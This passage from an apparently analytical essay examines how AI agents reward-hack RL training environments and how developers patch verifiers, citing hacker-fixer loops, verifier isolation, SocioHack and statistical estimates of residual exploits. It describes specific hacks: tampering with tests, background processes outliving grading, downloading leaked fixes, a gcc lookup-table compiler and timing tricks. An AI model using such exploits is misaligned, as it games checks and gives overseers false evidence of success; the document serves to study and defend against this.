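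One likely reason is that the KernelBench verifier was searched more for exploits. Fixers working on 45 KernelBench tasks contributed patches to the shared store, and nearly all of that work applied to every task. Terminal Bench tasks share some standard testing code, but each also has its own tests, which had to be repaired in at most ten rounds of attack. A developer with a thousand environments built on one verifier may therefore be better off than one with fifty environments that each have their own verifier.

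The success rate of hinted attacks fell less, from 50 to 39 percent. The hints described eight exploits that people had discovered, most of which tamper with a program that the tests depend on. The most successful exploit, which leaves a process running in the background until grading begins, worked 87 percent of the time before the patches and 73 percent afterwards. The tests ran in the same container that the agent had just been using, so patching the tests could do little about changes the agent had made elsewhere in the container.

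Patches sometimes made a known class of attack easier. When the hacker in the loop couldn't read the verifier, the share of hinted attacks that succeeded, as confirmed by an AI judge, rose from 43 to 51 percent after patching. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hacker never trying attacks of the hinted kind, so the fixer left them open, while its patches for other exploits added scripts that the hinted attacks could also tamper with. These patches would count towards r, the average number of faults that a repair leaves behind or creates, but the result doesn't give a value for r.

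The patched verifiers also rejected more honest work. The pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts fell from 76.1 percent before patching to 65.2 percent afterwards, a loss of about one in seven passes. A model now filled the solver's role, but the solver only has to find one solution that passes, so a patch can reject many others and still be accepted. In a task that involved debugging a statistical program, a fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking a sign that the program had finished correctly, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

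For some tasks, no patch to the verifier can work. One such task required the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't check whether the agent overwrote the file. The developers would have to give the verifier access to the underlying storage, change the task or drop it. If they keep the task as it is, the attack success rate can only converge to a floor above zero, however long they go on patching.

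### Isolating the verifier

Zeng and colleagues ran their loop on verifiers they had already moved into separate sandboxes. Each sandbox received only the files on a list, so the agent could no longer tamper directly with the tools the tests used. The fixer could change the verifier, the agent's environment or the list.

The hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, and the loop ran for up to 15 rounds. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Each figure is a percentage of about 306 attempts, three per task.

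| Version of the verifiers | Honest solutions passed | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Isolated, no patches | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Isolated, one checked repair | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Isolated, one unchecked repair | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| Isolated, full loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
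| Full loop without isolation | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Isolated, loop's hacker can't read the verifier | 93.8 | 25.8 | 15.7 | 91.2 |
| Isolated, loop without checks on patches | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Isolation alone more than halved unhinted success and stopped most of the hinted attacks, without any loss of honest solutions. It hardly affected verifier-aware attacks, because an isolated verifier still has to judge the files it receives, and a model that has read the code can often produce files that satisfy it. The initial lists also usually included the agent's whole working folder, which in one task let the agent submit altered tests along with its solution. When the researchers stopped the fixer from changing the list, the full loop reduced verifier-aware success only to 86.6 percent.

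Patching was a poor substitute for isolation. Without isolation, 82 percent of hinted attacks still worked after the full loop. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' BenchJack finding that patches are easy to get around when the agent and the evaluator share an environment. Isolation is also practical in a real training run. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the developers graded each submission in a separate environment and removed later version history from the tasks.

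Access to the verifier's code mattered almost as much. When the hacker in the loop couldn't see the code, the whole process only reduced Opus 5's success rate without hints from 30.1 to 25.8 percent. Developers can always see their own verifiers' code, so they can give a search model an advantage that the agent in training lacks.

### One repair or many

To test whether fixing many exploits at once is enough, Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated verifier and then made a single repair. With the same checks on patches as in the loop, verifier-aware attack success fell to 83.3 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for the loop. Without the checks, the single repair lowered it further, to 72.5 percent, but rejected more honest solutions.

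The comparison somewhat favours the loop because the loop used more computing. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the loop cost $153 for 105 tasks and the single repairs cost $25, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to say how much of the gap in results comes from working in rounds. At about $1.45 a task, the loop's price would rarely stop a developer from using it. The fourth premise of the patching argument, that developers can find the remaining exploits affordably, is more likely to fail because the search model can't find them at all than because the search costs too much.

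Working in rounds does have one advantage over extra attacks on the original verifier, because it also tests the patches. In one task, the agent had to correct a calculation in an astronomy library. The hacker began by replacing the tests. After a patch, it disabled the function that compared answers with expected values, and when the fixer wrote a new comparison function, it tampered with that too. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests and ended the run early. The single repair for this task still relied on the vulnerable comparison function. Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks beat that repair in all three attempts but failed in all three against the loop's final version.

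This sequence looks much like the nearest unblocked strategy pattern. After each patch, the hacker found a close variant or another weakness in the same part of the verifier. The exploits stopped, at least in three attempts by a stronger model, once the fixer switched from protecting particular functions to checking the results independently.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar attack-and-repair loop to 101 known vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In 41 percent of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the first one. The final patches from repeated repair blocked 84.7 percent of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes stop, compared with 78.1 percent for patches from a single repair.

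The proportion was higher in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, an AI judge graded open-ended answers, mostly to medical questions, against lists of criteria called rubrics. The attacker had to write an answer that scored well but was as useless as possible. During training, it found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases (84 percent).

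Even so, repair greatly reduced the exploits' scoring advantage. Dai and colleagues also rewrote weak rubrics before training on them, which cut the useless answer's average lead over an honest one from 0.43 points to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is full marks. Training strengthens the answers that score above others on the same task, so an exploit with no lead is much less dangerous than one with a large lead. A count of exploits would not show this improvement, because exploits remained after the rewriting.

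### Patches that reject honest solutions

The full loop checks each patch in three ways. A model reviews whether the patch changes what the task requires, the loop replays known honest solutions, and a fresh solver attempts the task without seeing the verifier. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks, the share of Opus 5's honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2 percent, 20 points below the full loop. Most of the decline came in the first two rounds, which brought the share down to 74.8 percent.

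The unchecked verifiers were also harder to attack: verifier-aware attacks succeeded 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent with the checks. A developer who looked only at attacks would therefore choose the version that rejects more than a quarter of honest work. That choice would harm training, because a model that earns no reward for an honest solution learns to avoid whatever it did, and any exploit that still works becomes more rewarding by comparison.

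Replaying old solutions catches only some of these errors. In a task to build an image classifier, a fixer shortened the list of files that reached the verifier. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but a fresh solver had split its program across two files, and one of them was no longer on the list. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file while keeping its other defences. Even if the 11 stored solutions were a random sample, a patch that breaks one in ten honest solutions would pass the replay about 31 percent of the time.

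Extra tests can also be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 430,215 generated correctness tests to a set of programming problems. A solution could fail a new test because the solution, the test or the problem was wrong, so they kept only tests on which human solutions agreed and dropped problems that looked unreliable.

Verifiers also reject honest work before anyone hardens them. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including instructions that asked for too much and software that had changed since the release. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. Careful repair can therefore raise the honest pass rate, so keeping it unchanged is a modest goal.

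### Attackers who can read the verifier

The gap between unhinted and verifier-aware attacks was widest on KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 of its tasks, using the somewhat stronger GPT-5.6-Terra in the loop and measuring speed outside the process that ran the agent's program. Afterwards, three strong models each succeeded in at most 2 percent of trials with unhinted attacks, but with verifier-aware attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44 percent, GPT-5.6-Sol in 63 percent and Opus 5 in 81 percent.

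The two teams patched the verifiers separately, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. But together the results suggest that a KernelBench verifier can resist nearly every attack by a model that can't see it and still contain exploits that the same model would find by reading the code. The success rate can therefore converge to zero for one kind of attacker while the environment is still far from free of exploits.

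One KernelBench task shows how the loop can stop too soon. The agent had to compute averages over a large table of numbers. The hacker first tampered with the reference answers. It then returned correct results when the verifier was checking them but skipped much of the computation when it was being timed, and later it reused an earlier result. After five accepted patches, the hacker failed three times in a row and the loop ended. The search had converged for Terra, but Opus 5, a stronger model, then found another exploit that moved the calculation to a processor the timer didn't measure. This is similar to the untimed parallel queue in *CUDA-L1*.

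### Fitting growth curves to the rounds

Zeng and colleagues also measured Opus 5's success on Terminal Bench after 2, 5 and 10 rounds of the loop. Together with the isolated starting point and the final result, these measurements give five points for each kind of attack, which is just enough to try the growth models on.

The models describe a cumulative count of faults found. A rough equivalent here is the number of percentage points by which the success rate has fallen since round 0. If this total follows the Goel–Okumoto curve, the success rate after k rounds decays exponentially to a floor. If it follows Musa–Okumoto, the success rate keeps falling with the logarithm of k. Each curve has three adjustable parameters, including the starting level. The better least-squares fit for unhinted attacks is exponential:

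12.3 + 17.8e^(−0.56k).

For verifier-aware attacks, it is logarithmic:

96.0 − 7.1 ln(1 + 6k).

| Rounds | Unhinted, observed | Exponential fit | Verifier-aware, observed | Logarithmic fit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

An exponential curve fits the unhinted attacks better than a logarithmic one, with squared errors that sum to 0.3 rather than 3.8. For the verifier-aware attacks, the logarithmic curve fits better, with a sum of 3.4 compared with 23 for the exponential. The best exponential curve for these attacks levels off at about 65 percent, but the observed rate had already dropped below that by round 15.

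Taken at face value, the unhinted result supports convergence to a floor. The loop quickly closed the exploits that Luna could find and fix, but about 12 percent of Opus 5's attacks relied on others. More rounds with the same model would achieve little, and a developer would need a better hacker, a better fixer or a redesigned task. The verifier-aware result doesn't support convergence in any of the four senses. The attack success rate was still falling after 15 rounds, but each doubling of the rounds removes only about five percentage points.

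The fits are illustrative, because the data are too thin to settle which curve is right. With about 306 attempts per point, chance alone typically moves a success rate by two or three percentage points, and by more if attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Between rounds 5 and 15, unhinted successes fell from about 40 to 37, so the apparent floor depends on a difference of three attempts. With this much sampling error, the data don't rule out either of the rejected curves. The choice of curve also changes the forecast considerably. After 100 rounds, unhinted attacks would still succeed 12 percent of the time under the exponential curve, but about 6 percent under the logarithmic one. For verifier-aware attacks, the rates would be 65 percent and about 50 percent.

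Using rounds as the horizontal axis is also a problem, because the loop stops early on tasks where the hacker runs out of exploits, so later rounds involve less searching. This could flatten both curves even if further searching would have been just as productive. Wood had the same difficulty at Tandem, where the growth models gave credible results only when he measured testing in processor time.

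Finally, the number of tasks still open to attack is a little closer to a count of faults than a success rate is. After the full loop, Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three unhinted attempts on 18 of the 102 tasks, and at least once in three verifier-aware attempts on 73. At least 73 of the verifiers therefore still had an exploit, although for most of them Opus 5 had to read the code to find it.

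An agent in training falls between these two kinds of attacker. It usually can't read the verifier, but each reward shows whether an attempt passed, and over thousands of attempts the agent can learn a lot about what the verifier checks.

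## Patching while the model is being trained

Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. ran their hacker-fixer loops with models whose weights stayed fixed. In a training run, the attacker is the model being trained, and every exploit that earns reward changes its weights.

### How reward changes the search

Developers commonly have the model attempt each task several times and compare the results. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the model attempts each task 16 times, and training strengthens or weakens the behaviour in each attempt according to its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt gets a reward of 1 through an exploit and the other 15 get 0, the difference for that attempt is 15/16, but it would be zero if all 16 got 1. Training therefore strengthens an exploit most on tasks that the model can't otherwise do.

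Exploits can also make up a much larger share of rewarded attempts than of all attempts. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which a model copied leaked solutions in 12 percent of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. Those attempts made up 43 percent of the rewarded attempts.

A simplified example shows how one exploit can replace another. Suppose a task is too hard for the model. It uses exploit A in 1 percent of attempts and exploit B in 0.01 percent, and fails in the rest. Each training step makes every rewarded behaviour 1.5 times as likely relative to the unrewarded ones. After 20 steps, the model uses A in 96 percent of attempts and B in about 1 percent. The developers then patch A, so that only B earns a reward. Twelve steps later, the model uses B in more than half of its attempts.

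B became almost 100 times as common before the patch, although nobody had changed the environment. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, B would still occur once in 10,000 attempts. Software testers learn too, but a failure doesn't automatically make them repeat whatever caused it, and a repair doesn't push them towards the next fault.

A patch is more likely to succeed if the model can already do the task honestly some of the time. Suppose it starts with honest solutions in 1 percent of attempts and uses A equally often. After the patch, honest solutions and B grow at the same rate, so honest solutions take over and B never exceeds about 1 percent.

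Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's starting behaviour strongly influences what training produces.

My example's two exploits compete but don't otherwise affect each other. In practice, learning one exploit may help a model find others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on example exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5 percent. A model that rarely cheats may still be good at finding exploits, and later training could make it use them more often.

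### SocioHack: patching written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests repeated patching against a model that is still being trained. It introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 recreate real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those systems in invented worlds.

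One environment based on real rules rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. A known loophole is to buy a cheaper ticket to a city further on and leave the airport at the connection. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, and writes a plan in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects and gives a score.
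3. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Other plans earn more if they outscore the rest of their group, and there is a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Training updates the model. Each successful loophole becomes a written patch, which joins the rules for the next round.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, for ten rounds. They compared this training with three methods that made the same number of attempts without updating the model. The first drew one large sample of plans with no patches. The second, iterative prompting, showed the model the growing list of patches. The third, evolutionary prompting, had a language model combine and alter earlier candidates. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

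| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| One large sample | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |

Iterative prompting is the most useful comparison because, like reinforcement learning, it reacts to patches, but it does not learn from reward. Reinforcement learning beat it by 18 percentage points on the real rules, but by only five on the planted loopholes and one in the invented worlds, where a large sample from the untrained model did better than either. The paper's explanation is that these environments have one main loophole each, which leaves little to adapt to after the first success. That is plausible, but it means the case for a stronger, learning attacker rests mostly on the results from the real rules.

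What the model learned did carry over to new rules. Its best checkpoint, trained only on the real regulations, beat models trained directly on the other two sets by over 15 percentage points in the share of loopholes found in each set. Choosing that checkpoint after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat.

The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the environments based on real rules:

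| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Three of the five reached their best score by round 12, but the total number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. Many patches banned a plan's wording or visible features but left its mechanism intact, much as some software repairs remove only a symptom. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans used the same exploit in language that complied with the patches. Counting mechanisms instead of loopholes would have given lower totals, which might have levelled off.

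The reward scheme probably also kept the model searching for new plans. A plan that complied with every patch earned between 0.5 and 1.5 out of 2, even if its score was far below the record, so new plans could still earn a reward after patches had closed the most valuable loopholes. By contrast, in a coding task with pass-or-fail tests, an attempt that no longer passes earns nothing.

The search also showed signs of getting harder. In the final round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five environments. If this rate counts plans that complied with every patch, the model produced none in those four, although one round is a small sample. Continued accumulation is also compatible with a logarithmic curve, on which discoveries become steadily rarer but never stop.

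Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20 delayed the model's discovery of its first loophole, but the model still found most of the known ones.

Language models wrote the patches, simulated the consequences and judged which loopholes matched known ones. In human checks, people agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 comparisons and accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. Still, a model could earn reward from the simulator's mistakes. Four other open models, all smaller than the main one, found between 46 and 52 percent of the loopholes in the real rules, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model. The researchers did not train any closed frontier models, and they treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real-world harm.

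### Fixes during full training runs

Developers' own reports are more realistic but contain less data about how discovery changes over time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited the run every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. In all, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

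The 305 fixes include repairs to crashes, broken tasks and checks that blocked honest work, so not all of them closed exploits. The most widespread way to cheat was to use leaked reference answers. This affected 60 environments, usually because the feedback to the agent revealed the answers. Many kinds of problem were first found in the model's attempts rather than in code reviews.

Some exploits seem to have replaced others, as in the example with A and B. In OpenSWE, a set of coding tasks, agents could find the official fix in the version history. After the developers removed that history, an audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the fix or the project's code from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, so training would have strongly favoured downloading. Zarov and colleagues don't say how many sessions used GitHub before the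 cleanup, so some of this behaviour may not have been new.

A task to write a C compiler provides a clearer case. The agents could see the test programs and use gcc, an existing compiler. To catch memorised answers, the verifier used copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the originals and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. When the developers also changed how the programs expressed their calculations, the table missed 98.6 percent of them. Zarov and colleagues draw the general lesson "Close the property, not the symptom," and consider new programs for every build the complete fix.

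The total of 305 fixes can't show whether discoveries slowed. It would be the same if 250 fixes had come in the first half of the run and 55 in the second, or the reverse. The developers also added environments during training, so fixes could have continued at a steady rate even if fewer and fewer exploits were left in each older environment.

*MiMo-V2.6* comes closer to providing a discovery curve. It plots the share of environments that the hack agent could exploit in each round of cleanup. But these rounds took place before training, so the curve describes the hack agent's search for exploits, not the model's search during training.

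The MiMo developers set the reward for each confirmed hack to zero, then recalculated the group's average reward. If other attempts in the group succeeded, this made the model less likely to repeat the hack, even if the environment still allowed it. Even when confirmed hacks made up less than 2 percent of attempts, they could number in the hundreds per step. Undetected hacks kept their reward, so training could favour exploits that the auditor missed.

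Other developers handle confirmed hacks differently. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes excluding them from training, which stops the model from learning the exploit but does not discourage it. Its developers also write blocking rules based on the hacks they observe. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developers removing a task altogether when they discovered a new hack in it. Removing a task can't introduce a new exploit, but it reduces the pool of training tasks, and Reflection's shrank over time.

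The most detailed timeline is in Maco-RL, though it concerns one grading fault and not a series of different exploits. A language model graded office tasks and was too lenient about malformed commands to the agent's tools. At step 93, one attempt earned full reward despite 90 rejected commands. By step 95, every attempt at these tasks contained rejected commands, and rewards soon collapsed. The developers tried three repairs, each time restarting from an earlier copy of the model:

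| Step of collapse | Restarted from | Change |
|---:|---:|---|
| 97 | 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each formatting error |
| 146 | 130 | Halve the response limit and cut the maximum turns from 150 to 50 |
| 187 | 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed command |

Training then remained stable up to step 270. Counting repeated steps, there were three collapses in 230 steps, followed by 100 steps without one. If the three collapses had fallen at random over all 330 steps, the last 100 would have had none about a third of the time. The way the final repair works is stronger evidence for it than those 100 steps, because an attempt with a malformed command could no longer earn any reward. The restarts also helped by discarding some of what the model had learned from the faulty grading. A patch applied without a restart leaves that behaviour in the model until further training changes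 it.

### How closely written rules resemble coding tasks

SocioHack probably understates how well patching works in well-built coding environments. In a coding task with pass-or-fail tests, an honest solution earns as much as an exploit, so a model that can do the task gains nothing by cheating. In SocioHack, a plan that respects the purpose of the rules usually scores less than one that uses a loophole. Developers of coding environments can also remove many exploits at once by isolating the verifier, whereas a written patch often leaves room for a new interpretation.

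Rajan's audit suggests that some coding environments have few easy exploits. Single attacks without repeated feedback succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a much lower share than on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. A model that learned from thousands of rewards might find more exploits.

However, some coding tasks share SocioHack's weaknesses. The C compiler task had an open-ended score, and the lookup table scored more than four times as high as the best honest solution. Even a model that could already write a good compiler would have had a strong incentive to cheat. Patching seems most likely to converge during training when the verifier is isolated, honest work can earn full reward, and the model can already do the task some of the time.

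The developers' reports are too incomplete to test this prediction. A test would require the date of each discovery, the number of attempts since the previous one, and the version of the model that made it. It would also have to separate new environments from old ones. Zarov and colleagues extracted a record of every session they audited, so they may already have most of this data.

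## What can be inferred when no further exploit is found

A common rule is to stop patching an environment once attacks on it stop succeeding. The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues, for example, stops after three failed attempts in a row. On KernelBench, three cut-down versions of the loop stopped under this rule after two, five and eight rounds. Hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro then succeeded against the three resulting verifiers 52, 6 and 2 percent of the time. Failure to find an exploit is some evidence that none remains, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts failed and who made them.

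### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Suppose each attempt to find an exploit has the same independent probability p of succeeding. If n attempts all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because with any higher p, a run of n failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The bound is 63 percent after three failed attempts, 5.9 percent after 49, and 1 percent after 300. It covers all exploits together, because an attempt succeeds if it finds any of them, and it places no limit on how many there are.

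The KernelBench exploit that slowed the reference program shows that many attempts can miss an exploit that exists. The hacker found that program in the computer's memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with access to the code used this exploit twice, but none of 49 attempts without access did. Zhong and colleagues note that finding it doesn't require the code, since an agent could work it out from the definition of speedup. The 49 failures suggest only that the chance per attempt without access was below about 6 percent, so it could have been 5 percent or one in a million.

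### Audits are much smaller than training runs

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a remaining exploit. An audit of 49 attempts would miss it 99.5 percent of the time. In 100,000 training attempts, the agent would find it about ten times on average, and the chance of never finding it is about 1 in 22,000. The average would actually be higher than ten, because each success earns reward and so makes the agent more likely to use the exploit again.

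In *MiMo-V2.6*, four training steps include about 100,000 attempts, but each step makes only 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. If the exploit works on only one task, the agent has a 0.16 percent chance of finding it each time that task comes up, and would need about 430 repetitions to have an even chance. Training is therefore much more likely to reveal exploits in a verifier that many tasks share than exploits that work on only one task.

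A large enough audit could in principle close the gap. To be 95 percent confident that a training run of M attempts will hit an exploit less than once on average, before accounting for any learning, a developer needs about 3M attempts with no exploit, three times as many as in the run itself. Reinforcement learning for MiMo's larger model cost $2.6 million, of which 43.8 percent, or about $1.1 million, was spent on generating attempts. Generating three times as many would cost about $3.4 million, more than all of the reinforcement learning.

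Auditors need fewer attempts if each one is more likely to find the exploit. If reading the verifier's code raised the chance of finding this exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 per attempt, an audit of 49 attempts would find it 92 percent of the time. This is a strong reason to give auditors the code, though nobody can know beforehand how much it will help them find an unknown exploit.

### Estimating the number of exploits from two searches

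A developer who has found some exploits can use statistical methods to estimate what remains undiscovered from the pattern of discoveries. Unlike growth-curve estimates of N, these methods don't depend on when each exploit was found.

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its introduction to software inspections to 1992. Suppose one search of an environment finds 20 exploits and a second, independent search finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The first search found two thirds of the exploits that the second one did. If it found two thirds of all exploits, the total is 30. The two searches found 25 different exploits between them, so about five remain. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂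 exploits with m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂/m.

With an overlap of 5 instead of 10, the estimated total would be 60, and half of the exploits would still be undiscovered.

Both searches must run on the same version of the environment. If the developers patch the exploits from the first search before the second begins, the overlap will be zero no matter how few exploits remain. An ordinary hacker-fixer loop therefore can't provide the overlap data, but a developer could get it by running two searches on an unpatched copy.

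The more serious problem is that searchers tend to miss the same exploits. Suppose an environment has 30 easy exploits, each of which a search finds with probability 0.8, and 70 hard ones, each with probability 0.02. Two searches would find about 25 each, with about 19 in common, and the estimated total would be about 34. They would have found 32 different exploits, so the developer would conclude that about two were left, when there were 68. The lists overlap this much, even though neither search influences the other, because the same exploits are easy for both.

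This bias affects real inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so its estimates of remaining faults are too low. They propose correcting the estimates with experience from earlier inspections. A similar correction might work for environments if developers recorded how many exploits turned up later.

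Two language models probably share more blind spots than two human inspectors, particularly if the models come from the same family. Zhong and colleagues see this as an advantage, arguing that a hacker similar to the agent in training is unlikely to miss exploits the agent would find. That is reasonable when one search is used to predict what the agent will find, at least until training changes the agent. But the same similarity makes a second search by a related model poor evidence about what the first one missed.

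False reports instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) calculates the error when one list is complete and correct. Suppose the first list contains all 20 real exploits, and the second has 20 entries, of which only 14 are real. The estimate is 20 × 20/14, or about 29 exploits, although only 20 exist. Errors of that size are plausible, since nearly a third of the apparent exploits in one of Rajan's experiments were the official fix.

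### Estimating the chance of a new find

The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. I. J. Good published it and credited it to Alan Turing. If n observations include f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the estimate is

f₁/n.

Suppose an audit records 200 successful hacks, and 12 of the mechanisms appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful hack will use a new mechanism is 12/200, or 6 percent, because if you removed one hack from the record at random, there would be a 12/200 chance that none of the other 199 used its mechanism. The 6 percent might come from one fairly common mechanism that the audit happened to miss or from hundreds of very rare ones.

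*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this and related methods from ecology into software testing. It treats each test input as an animal a biologist has caught, and the path the input takes through the program as the animal's species. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on an image-decoding program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance was about 8 in ten million.

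A rule like "stop after three failures" relies on the time since the last discovery, which would have been misleading here. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, although the Good-Turing estimate implied a new path every minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate implied one about every 15 minutes.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with the Chao1 formula, which adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. This estimate was less reliable. At 12 hours, it implied about 1,430 paths remained, but the fuzzer found only about 450 more by the end of the week. At 24 hours, it implied about 107 remained, and the fuzzer found about 300 more. Estimating the chance of a new find is generally safer than estimating the total, because the total depends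 on kinds so rare that the data contain almost no evidence of them.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing formula to the decision to release software. It treats each encounter between a beta tester and a bug as an observation, and presents f₁/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a bug nobody has seen. The bound holds only on average. In the paper's simulation of 50 encounters with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true chance 7.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 43 percent of the samples. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore add a margin.

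They also point out that what the formula measures depends on who does the sampling. With a fuzzer's inputs, it gives the chance that the fuzzer will find something new, and with users' encounters, the chance that a user will. Likewise, if a special hacker model produces the observations, the result is a forecast about that model, so a forecast about training requires attempts by the model being trained.

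### Searches that learn as they go

Good-Turing also assumes that the next observation comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Many fuzzers violate this by design. They keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make further inputs, so they become better at reaching the code nearby. Ten minutes into Böhme's experiment, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the fuzzer reached 83.3 percent.

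Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk that a greybox fuzzer will still find an error. An engineer who trusted these estimators might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk she thought she had already reached.

Correcting for the bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other two gave estimates that were too high, by average factors of about 70 and 33. For a fuzzer that doesn't adapt, their best estimator was usually fairly accurate.

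An agent in training resembles the adaptive fuzzer, because reward makes it repeat and vary whatever worked. The agent may change more than the fuzzer does, since a fuzzer only accumulates new starting points while training alters how the agent chooses every action. The estimators could still be useful for a fixed copy of the model, but the result would not apply to the model a thousand training steps later.

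### The limits of testing

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants face a harder version of this problem. Critical aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that no feasible amount of testing can show that complex software meets this requirement.

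Their argument is about how belief should change after a period without failures. Someone who begins in complete ignorance of the failure rate, and then sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

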